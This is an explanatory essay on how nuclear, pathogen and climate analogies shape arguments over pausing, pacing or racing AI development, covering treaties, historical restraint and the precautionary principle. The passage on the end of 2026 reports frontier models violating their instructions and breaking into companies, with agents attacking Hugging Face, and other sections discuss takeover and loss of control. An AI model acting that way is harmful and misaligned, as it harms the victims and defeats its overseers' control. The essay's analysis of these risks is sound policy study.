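# Nuclear, Climate and Other Catastrophe Comparisons in the Debate over How Fast to Deploy AI

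## What it means to borrow a risk from another field

People who argue about how fast companies should build and release artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older dangers, such as nuclear weapons, nuclear power stations, climate change, pandemics, aircraft or medicines. They draw on the comparison to say what governments and companies should do. This is a kind of risk framing, which means presenting one danger through the features and lessons of another, better-known one. The field that supplies the lessons is called the source field. Such comparisons are attractive because the worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened, so there is no record of them to study, as there is for older dangers.

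The comparison with nuclear weapons has caught on more widely than any other, as Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), and people use it to argue both for international oversight of AI and for a race to build it. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count his idea among several that borrow from nuclear governance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to ask for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, by which it meant systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It wanted Congress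 to fund multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted AI supplies to have a priority rating under the defence procurement rules. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Both proposals treat AI as a technology on the scale of the bomb, but they draw on different periods of the bomb's history. The Manhattan Project dates from 1942 to 1945, when the United States built the weapon before any enemy could. The IAEA was founded in 1957, when three states had the bomb and governments were trying to share the civilian benefits of nuclear technology without spreading the weapon further.

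Governments reasoned by analogy long before AI. A Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors describes how officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. According to the essay, the comparison they chose largely determined the policy they favored.

### The four parts of the argument

An argument that borrows a risk from another field has a source field, a feature AI supposedly shares with it, a lesson from that field's history, and a policy for AI. In the case for international inspection, the source field is nuclear weapons. The shared feature is dependence on scarce physical inputs, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. The lesson is that states can limit the spread of weapons by monitoring the inputs, and the policy is an agency that tracks the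 chips. In the case for a race, the shared feature is the advantage of getting the technology first, the lesson is that a state-funded crash programme can win, and the policy is to fund one.

It pays to take the parts one at a time, since an argument can be sound in most of them and still fail.

A comparison can go wrong in its choice of source field. "Nuclear" covers both bombs and power stations, which governments control for different reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US agency that regulates nuclear power plants. That may be a good idea, but someone who argues for it from the destructive power of the bomb has switched source fields, and a good record of keeping reactors safe is no evidence about how to stop a weapon from spreading. An arguer may also pick one field and ignore the rest. In *Three Lenses on the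 AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing, and he thinks all three comparisons hold at once. The nuclear comparison leads him to audits, incident reporting and export controls, and the industrial one to retraining and wage insurance.

A comparison can rest on a feature that only one of the two fields has. Klyman and Piliero point out that a nuclear power station can run on fuel that nobody has enriched to bomb grade, so inspectors have something definite to look for. AI has no such line between peaceful and harmful systems, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An agreement that permits civilian AI and forbids the dangerous kind would therefore lack the boundary that nuclear agreements depend on. The racing argument has a similar weakness. In Caixin's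 *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), whose title means "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", the historian Adam Tooze points out that AI grew up in the private sector, out of the search engine and advertising business. He thinks that invoking Los Alamos, where government scientists designed the bomb, gives a cleaned-up picture of the present danger.

The shared feature is often a tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. Nobody has observed an AI system taking control from humanity, and people who fear this could happen describe it through scenarios. These are detailed stories or model runs, and they need not be forecasts. A scenario can show how a disaster might unfold without establishing how likely it is. That uncertainty can be easy to miss when AI is compared with nuclear war, whose physical mechanism everyone accepts.

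A lesson borrowed from another field can rest on bad history. Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security, as Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, so an advocate of a closed national AI programme would be wrong to cite the project as proof that a government can build such a thing in secret and keep its lead. The same episode can also yield largely unrelated lessons. The commissioners drew a lesson about speed and money from the Manhattan Project, while Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes from it that scientists have great influence over what they build, and a moral responsibility to match.

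Some lessons are general rules that owe little to any single episode. The best known is the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full proof is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Applied to AI, it would allow a government to act on incomplete evidence of danger. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on the developer, so a company could not proceed until it had produced evidence of safety, which it may be unable to do for a new kind of system.

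Finally, a policy can fail even if the comparison uses the right field, the right feature and the right lesson. Making Science Public (2024), a blog on the language of science, quotes an objector who holds that nuclear-inspired rules "won't prevent people from building powerful AIs" and will shield technology companies from competition. Treaties also need verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. Arms inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but it is much less clear what they would count in a data centre, where the same chips can switch from a forbidden project to a permitted one within a day.

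### Slowing what, and by how much

A call to "slow AI down" may refer to development, which is building more capable AI systems, or to deployment, which is releasing them for use inside a company or to the public. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

There are also several options for how fast to go. A pause halts some or all frontier development, either for a time or until developers meet some condition. Pacing deliberately keeps frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Licensing doesn't set a speed but requires an authority's permission for certain steps, such as a release or a large training run. At full speed, developers go as fast as their money and engineers allow.

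A comparison may support one AI policy but not another. Medicines regulators stop a company from selling a drug before it has passed its trials, but they do not stop chemists from designing stronger drugs. The comparison with medicines therefore supports licensing deployment but not, so far, pacing development. A virus that escapes from a laboratory harms people before anyone has tried to sell anything, so the comparison with dangerous pathogens bears on the research itself. Which comparison suits AI depends on where the harm begins. Gibbons attributes much of it to people who use released models maliciously. If harm can also begin in a company's own tests, a licence to sell would come too late to prevent it.

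Advocates of a pause, of pacing and of full speed also need different evidence from the source field. Those who want a pause need a field in which going on at any speed was too dangerous. Those who want pacing need one in which people made good use of the extra time. Those who want full speed have to show that delay caused deaths, or that it would have let a less scrupulous rival develop the technology first.

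A proposal can favor slower AI development and faster deployment, so labeling it "for speed" or "for caution" would be misleading. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) rejects pacing in its title but urges companies to stop racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. Under its proposal, each frontier developer would promise at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. According to an estimate cited in the column, developers now use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run their systems for any purpose.

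### The 2023 statement and the catalogue of metaphors

The most famous comparison of AI with other catastrophes is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

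The statement is incomplete as an argument, and its drafters meant it to be short. It contains two source fields and a feature that all three dangers share, the threat to whole societies. It contains no lesson from history and no policy, so people who would have disagreed about a treaty, a licensing agency or a pause could all sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces the preamble, in which the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and said they hoped to open up discussion.

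The sentence also groups together dangers of different sizes. A catastrophic risk threatens very large numbers of people, while an existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction from AI would be an existential risk by definition, but a pandemic or a nuclear war could be a catastrophe without coming close to either outcome. The press release's headline placed the AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size, although the signatories had endorsed only a claim about priority.

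Pandemics and nuclear war are two comparisons out of a great many. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collected 55 analogies from expert, official and public debate and sorted them into five groups:

- essence, or what AI is: a black box, a brain, an alien;
- operation, or how it works: an agent, an evolutionary process, a "stochastic parrot" that matches patterns without understanding them;
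- relation, or how people stand towards it: a tool, an animal, a slave, a being with moral claims of its own;
- function, or what people can use it for: a judge, a weapon, a companion, the new electricity;
- impact, or its unintended effects: a pollutant, a revolutionary technology, a driver of global catastrophe.

Maas's catalogue of analogies for AI records what each one leads policymakers to notice, which helps explain the disagreement over the nuclear comparison. It lists nuclear weapons under function, as a "critical strategic asset", a comparison that draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. It lists catastrophic and existential risk under impact, which raises the question of whether to pause or halt progress towards advanced AI. The commissioners who wanted a new Manhattan Project were thinking of the bomb as an asset, while the signatories of 2023 were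 thinking of what happens if somebody uses it. Even a less dramatic label such as "product" has consequences, because it brings in product-safety law, which Maas warns may miss any risk that arises during development.

A 2011 experiment cited by Maas suggests that a metaphor can shift people's policy preferences without reversing them. Researchers described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". Participants who read the "beast" version leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read the "virus" version gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A majority of the "virus" group still favoured law and order, though it was smaller than in the "beast" group.

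### The dispute at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, governments and companies had to decide how fast to deploy AI, and the choice of comparison bore on that decision. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) recounts that frontier models had violated their instructions during company tests and in some cases broken into real companies. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), and he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He preferred voluntary commitments,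 and on 29 September he and the leading companies agreed on safety standards with independent audits (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). The companies want the committee that will judge their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). Some critics wanted far more. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving systems, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI a bigger danger than an AI takeover. Congress was divided, and Garekar, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), thought significant legislation unlikely before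 a major incident. Such an incident would be a focusing event, an accident or attack that suddenly draws public and political attention to a risk, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Both camps draw on much the same source fields, and each field offers something to either of them.

| Source field | Lesson drawn for caution | Lesson drawn for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Rivals can agree on limits and inspections | The first country to build the weapon gains the advantage |
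| Nuclear power | Operators should need a licence before they start a reactor | Heavy regulation can hold back a useful technology |
| Climate change | Waiting for full proof can make harm irreversible | A country that holds back alone gains little while rivals carry on |
| Pandemics and pathogens | One laboratory accident can spread across the world | Faster research brings vaccines sooner |
| Aircraft and medicines | Makers should demonstrate safety before release | Slow approval keeps benefits from people who need them |

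## The case for restraint drawn from nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Most technologies become safer through their accidents. After an airliner crashes, for example, investigators find the part that failed and the manufacturer redesigns it. The case for restraint rests on the claim that a few technologies cannot improve this way, because one failure or one hostile user could do harm that nobody could recover from. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the standard examples. Proponents add that societies have held such technologies back before, and that advanced AI belongs among them. Critics may think restraint is unnecessary because AI is much less dangerous than a plague, or they may accept the danger but think restraint is hopeless.

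### A ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most uncompromising version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book is about artificial superintelligence, a system better than people at almost every mental task. They think everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds one with anything like present methods.

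*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the steps of the argument for AI doom. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from these numbers what it will do in new circumstances. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess engine pursues a win. Those goals may not be the ones its makers intended, just as natural selection favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humanity and would win any conflict with it.

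Yudkowsky and Soares compare prevention with three kinds of engineering to show how hard it would be. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when no one can reach it. The reaction in a nuclear reactor can grow faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent adversary who looks for every flaw, and with AI that adversary might be the system itself. Kraus accepts that such comparisons are informative but doubts that they settle anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways in which superintelligence would be worse than nuclear weapons. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.

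His more serious objection is that the authors assume a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. AI resembles the space probe if there is such a break. But if capabilities grow gradually, AI is more like aircraft, because engineers can use each generation to make the next one safer. Kraus thinks nobody knows which is right, and adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

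*Resources for Chapter 13*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, reports that the book would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight and would make research towards superintelligence a crime. The ban would apply to governments as well as companies. Present chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, as could medical AI if it had adequate oversight and did not become too general. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page on the book's website, says most people would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often.

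The ban would ultimately rest on force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, and suggests that another eighty years without superintelligence, about as long as the world has lived with the atomic bomb, might be enough. Reason calls all this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* replies that controls on AI need be no more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons technology, as long as frontier AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips. It concedes that a laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, and that policing laptops would be a very different matter.

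Yudkowsky and Soares are not cautious about technology in general. They believe that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They make an exception for AI because of what is at stake. *Are you anti-technology?* distinguishes gambling with the lives of oneself, customers or bystanders from gambling with the whole species. Their argument therefore relies little on the precautionary principle, and examples of excessive caution don't refute it, since Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with most of them.

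### The draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It borrows heavily from nuclear agreements. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) traces the treaty's opening prohibition to Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its monitoring of chip factories to the IAEA's work at reactors.

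AI has no equivalent of the line between reactor fuel and bomb-grade uranium, a problem Klyman and Piliero raised, so the drafters instead based their limits on the computation used to train a model. They measured it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train above 10²⁴. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took.

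Owners would also have to place any cluster larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone who hid a cluster that size could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

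This threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and training at that level would not be monitored. The treaty therefore also restricts research into much more efficient training, training spread over scattered machines, and better AI chips. The drafters call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative to this one. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

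The treaty would leave existing models running, and companies would keep ownership of their data centres. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials and climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that the restrictions would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and a government could abuse the monitoring. The halt might last decades. One condition for ending it would be several years of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

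The permission to keep running existing models has become harder to defend. In August 2025 the drafters judged that these models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through ordinary use. If models can do AI research, inspectors have to check what the models are working on, which is far harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. By the end of 2026 the head of Anthropic and his critics were arguing about how long a company should keep its newest model away from AI research.

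### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wants the United States to stop before China has agreed to anything. The group said so in response to Amodei's second essay on pacing, of 30 November 2026, in which he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks that learning how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that a slowdown at home therefore cannot make the risk very small.

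Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international deal, either the MIRI treaty or the group's own Plan A. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

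The group considers milder measures too weak because, in its modelling, they gain little time. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Amodei promised to try would gain about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and delaying one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days. These figures are medians of wide distributions from a model the group built itself.

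A pause by one country would also have little time to work. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, negotiators would have only those months before America lost its lead. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company, which would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if no one followed. But he warns that such a promise would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies tend not to do. Lifland's plan has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide when China "seems" determined to race.

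Semafor's *View* reports that Plan A would halt frontier development for a couple of years while data centres multiplied and businesses put existing AI to use. Its columnist believes that present capabilities could support years of growth, but he considers the plan's politics close to fantasy.

### Four times that scientists held back

Advocates of restraint look to history for people who gave up something they could have built or published. One of the earliest is Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, he asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish measurements of the neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because they would help German physicists judge whether a bomb was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie did not, and by April his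 team had published its measurements in *Nature*, which ended the attempt after about two months.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. From 1940 American journals held back papers on uranium, and Fermi kept quiet about his finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a poor measurement of their own, turned to scarce heavy water instead. The secrecy lasted until 1945, and the physicists lost little by it except prompt credit. But they all kept working. Szilard helped to design the first reactor and drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. His example supports hiding dangerous findings from a rival, which a government in a race would also want.

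Biologists in the 1970s halted some of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown how to do this only the year before, and the signatories feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or the genes of a tumour virus might escape. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues, who cite the episode as a precedent, note that the rules still prohibited some work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. According to lecture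 slides from UCLA, its biohazard committee approved experiments under them over the next two years, and Congress never passed a law on genetic engineering. The general halt lasted about seven months and, for most laboratories, only delayed the work.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted far longer. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills to restrict it, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*. Yet in almost thirty years, no birth of a cloned child has been confirmed. Giving up cloning sacrificed little. It might have given some infertile people a genetically related child, but most had other routes to parenthood. Few doctors would have wanted to try it on women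 anyway, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs.

Mirror life is the most recent case, and the one in which the call for restraint came earliest in the technology's development. The molecules of all known organisms have a handedness, and a mirror bacterium would consist of their reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working towards a mirror cell. They gave up a research programme but no product, since they thought the organism was at least a decade away. The group did not ask for limits on research into single mirror molecules,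 which may make durable drugs.

Two years is too short to say that this restraint has worked, and people disagree about which earlier steps it should cover. Writing in *Issues in Science and Technology* in July 2025, Evans, Callender and colleagues called for a more nuanced public conversation about the benefits and risks of the precursor technologies. The MIRI treaty would face the same dispute over algorithms, because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one.

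### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the common belief that somebody will inevitably build any technology that is feasible and valuable. Her counterexamples include cloning, recombinant DNA, nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. She notes that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Some of these restraints were probably mistakes, which is a reason not to copy them, but they are still evidence that restraint can happen.

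Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, then studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the climate, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The value at stake was hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Some of the restraint came from law, and much of the rest came from social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing among doctors, which would have been worse than a fine. Norms can also break down quickly. After a leading figure in climate science broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

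### The objection from profit

Reason objects that AI is a general-purpose technology "already delivering significant health and productivity benefits", which nobody could have said of human cloning or mirror life. A sceptic can also compare the money involved in the four scientific episodes. Cloning, which had a small market and good substitutes, has stayed off limits for decades, while the general halt on recombinant DNA, which an industry was waiting to use, lasted seven months.

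Grace's cases address part of this, since cheap electricity and vaccines are very valuable. But AI Impacts has doubts about its own evidence here, because it is unclear who could have profited. More nuclear power would have benefited the public largely through better health, which utilities cannot charge for. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned more by delivering Covid vaccines two months sooner. An AI company, by contrast, can charge for a better model on the day it releases it. None of the cases combines a large private profit, the lack of a good substitute and a halt that rival countries all observed for many years.

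Yudkowsky and Soares reply that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. They add that a ban would leave today's AI on sale, so society would give up only improvements that, in their view, few people are clamouring for. This is more likely to persuade the public than the companies, whose investors have paid for future models as well as present ones. The authors' main answer is that nobody would profit from a superintelligence that killed everyone. That follows if they are right about the danger, but the objection is about how people will behave, and people who expect to get rich from AI will hold back only if they share the authors' view of the danger.

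Much therefore depends on how likely leaders think disaster is. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. But Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a government might be reckless enough to take the risk if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

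## The case for acting before proof drawn from climate change

Leaders who doubt that AI could cause a disaster often ask for more evidence. People who want earlier action reply that governments said the same about the climate, and that the harm built up while they waited. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Four decades of research narrowed that range only to about 2.5 to 4 degrees. While some governments held out for a more precise figure, the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 parts per million to more than 420, and the planet warmed substantially.

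Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI, decades could be too long.

The model for acting before proof is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protective measures. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first time the precautionary approach was codified globally.

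Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration requires less than many people assume. It removes one excuse for not taking cost-effective measures, but it does not specify what those measures should be or require anyone to prove that a product is safe. Bengio and colleagues go further and want developers of frontier AI to carry the burden of proof. *Taking control* (2023) goes further still and proposes that nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI until it is proven safe. A government could accept Principle 15 and reject both demands. The principle most easily supports cheap measures, such as compulsory incident reporting. It is harder to say whether a long halt would be cost-effective, because most of its value would lie in avoiding unlikely but extreme outcomes.

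Advocates of early action claim that AI resembles climate change in four ways: the harm is hard to undo, it may have thresholds, private companies gain while everyone bears the loss, and industry has reasons to hide what it knows.

### Harm that nobody can take back

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends on the total they have ever emitted. Climate scientists estimate about 0.45 degrees Celsius of warming for every thousand billion tonnes. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten years of waiting add almost 0.2 degrees. Ending emissions after that would hold the temperature roughly steady but would not lower it.

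The AI counterpart is the release of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make it work. Makrehchi points out that models spread cheaply once the weights are out. Anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, and a developer who later finds a flaw cannot make those people install a fix. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that falling costs have a similar effect. It cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls to about a thousandth in five years. On that trend, by 2029 anyone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for the price of a family car.

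But every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, whoever emits it, whereas a released model does harm only if somebody uses it harmfully, and nobody can calculate how often that will happen. A release is also a single decision by an identifiable company. A government could therefore require permission before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, though it could not license every tonne of carbon dioxide. For these reasons, the comparison with emissions supports control over release better than it supports slower development. Theft is an exception, because a stolen model might spread even if its developer never meant to release it. Kembery cites a 2024 report which found that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable states.

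### Thresholds

Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, beyond which a change continues by itself. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet, for example, rests on rock below sea level. As warm water melts its edge, the ice retreats onto deeper ground, where the exposed front is thicker and loses ice faster. Past a certain point, the retreat could continue even if the planet stopped warming.

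For AI, the supposed threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems might arrive sooner than the last until people could no longer check or stop the process. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned of such a point of no return, and Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton had recently given Congress "maybe a year" to act. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, argues in an essay summarised in Omni's *AI-forskaren* that once an incident is too big to ignore, it will probably be too late to intervene.

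The forum post *will agi arrive before the worst climate tipping points* notes that people may lock in the loss of West Antarctica fairly early, but that the ice would take a very long time to melt. Coastal cities could use that time to build defences or move. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likens global warming to a "soft takeoff", in which AI rises to power gradually, and suggests that advanced AI may leave less room for error. If so, early action matters even more for AI than for the climate.

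The evidence for a threshold is much weaker for AI. Geologists know that seas stood several metres higher about 125,000 years ago, when the planet was only slightly warmer than before industrialisation, which gives them good reason to think ice sheets can shrink a great deal. Nobody has watched an AI system improve itself out of human control, and shortages of chips, data or electricity might slow any such process before it got that far. *Taking control* argues that governments cannot wait until the danger is imminent because AI progress is exponential. Fast progress leaves less time to react, but it does not show that there is a point of no return.

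### Private gain and shared loss

A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue, while the damage falls on everyone, including people not yet born. Because the company bears so little of the harm, it burns more coal than is good for society. Bengio and colleagues fear a similar pattern in AI, where companies, armies and governments may cut corners on safety to get ahead, take the rewards and leave society with the consequences. One of their remedies is to make developers legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, which would make them pay for some of it.

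The parallel with climate change is weaker for the worst outcome, human extinction. An oil executive in the 1980s could expect to profit from fossil fuels and die before the seas rose much, but an AI executive who caused extinction would die with everyone else. That should make AI companies more careful, unless their leaders underestimate the risk or believe that a rival would take it anyway. Governments would also have far fewer parties to regulate with AI than with fossil fuels. Billions of people burn fuel, but only a few companies can afford the billion-dollar supercomputers behind frontier models, and Bengio and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on these models. AI may also have large shared benefits, possibly including ways to limit climate change.

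### Industries that disputed their own evidence

The tobacco industry is the classic example of a business that knew more than it admitted. In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers told readers of more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof smoking was a cause. A tobacco company described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the largest manufacturers had deceived the public for decades.

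Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that 63 to 83 percent of the warming projections reported by Exxon's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. Yet in 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told a conference in Beijing that temperatures in the middle of the next century would probably be much the same whether governments acted immediately or twenty years later. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observes that climate misinformation often comes from those considered to be doing the most damage. A government that lets such an industry decide how much proof is enough may delay action for a very long time.

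AI companies can also keep evidence to themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading developers complained in an open letter that the companies held a great deal of private information about their systems' risks and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. Bengio and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers and giving outside auditors access to a model from the start of its development.

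But the heads of AI companies have also publicized the danger, most famously when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, finds strong parallels between the AI and climate crises but thinks they differ here. He asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. He suspects that some people in AI dwell on the worst cases because this makes their expertise or their companies seem more valuable. If he is right, a chief executive's warning about AI is weaker evidence than Exxon's internal research, which went against the company's interests. A warning from someone who has given up a well-paid job is harder to attribute to self-interest.

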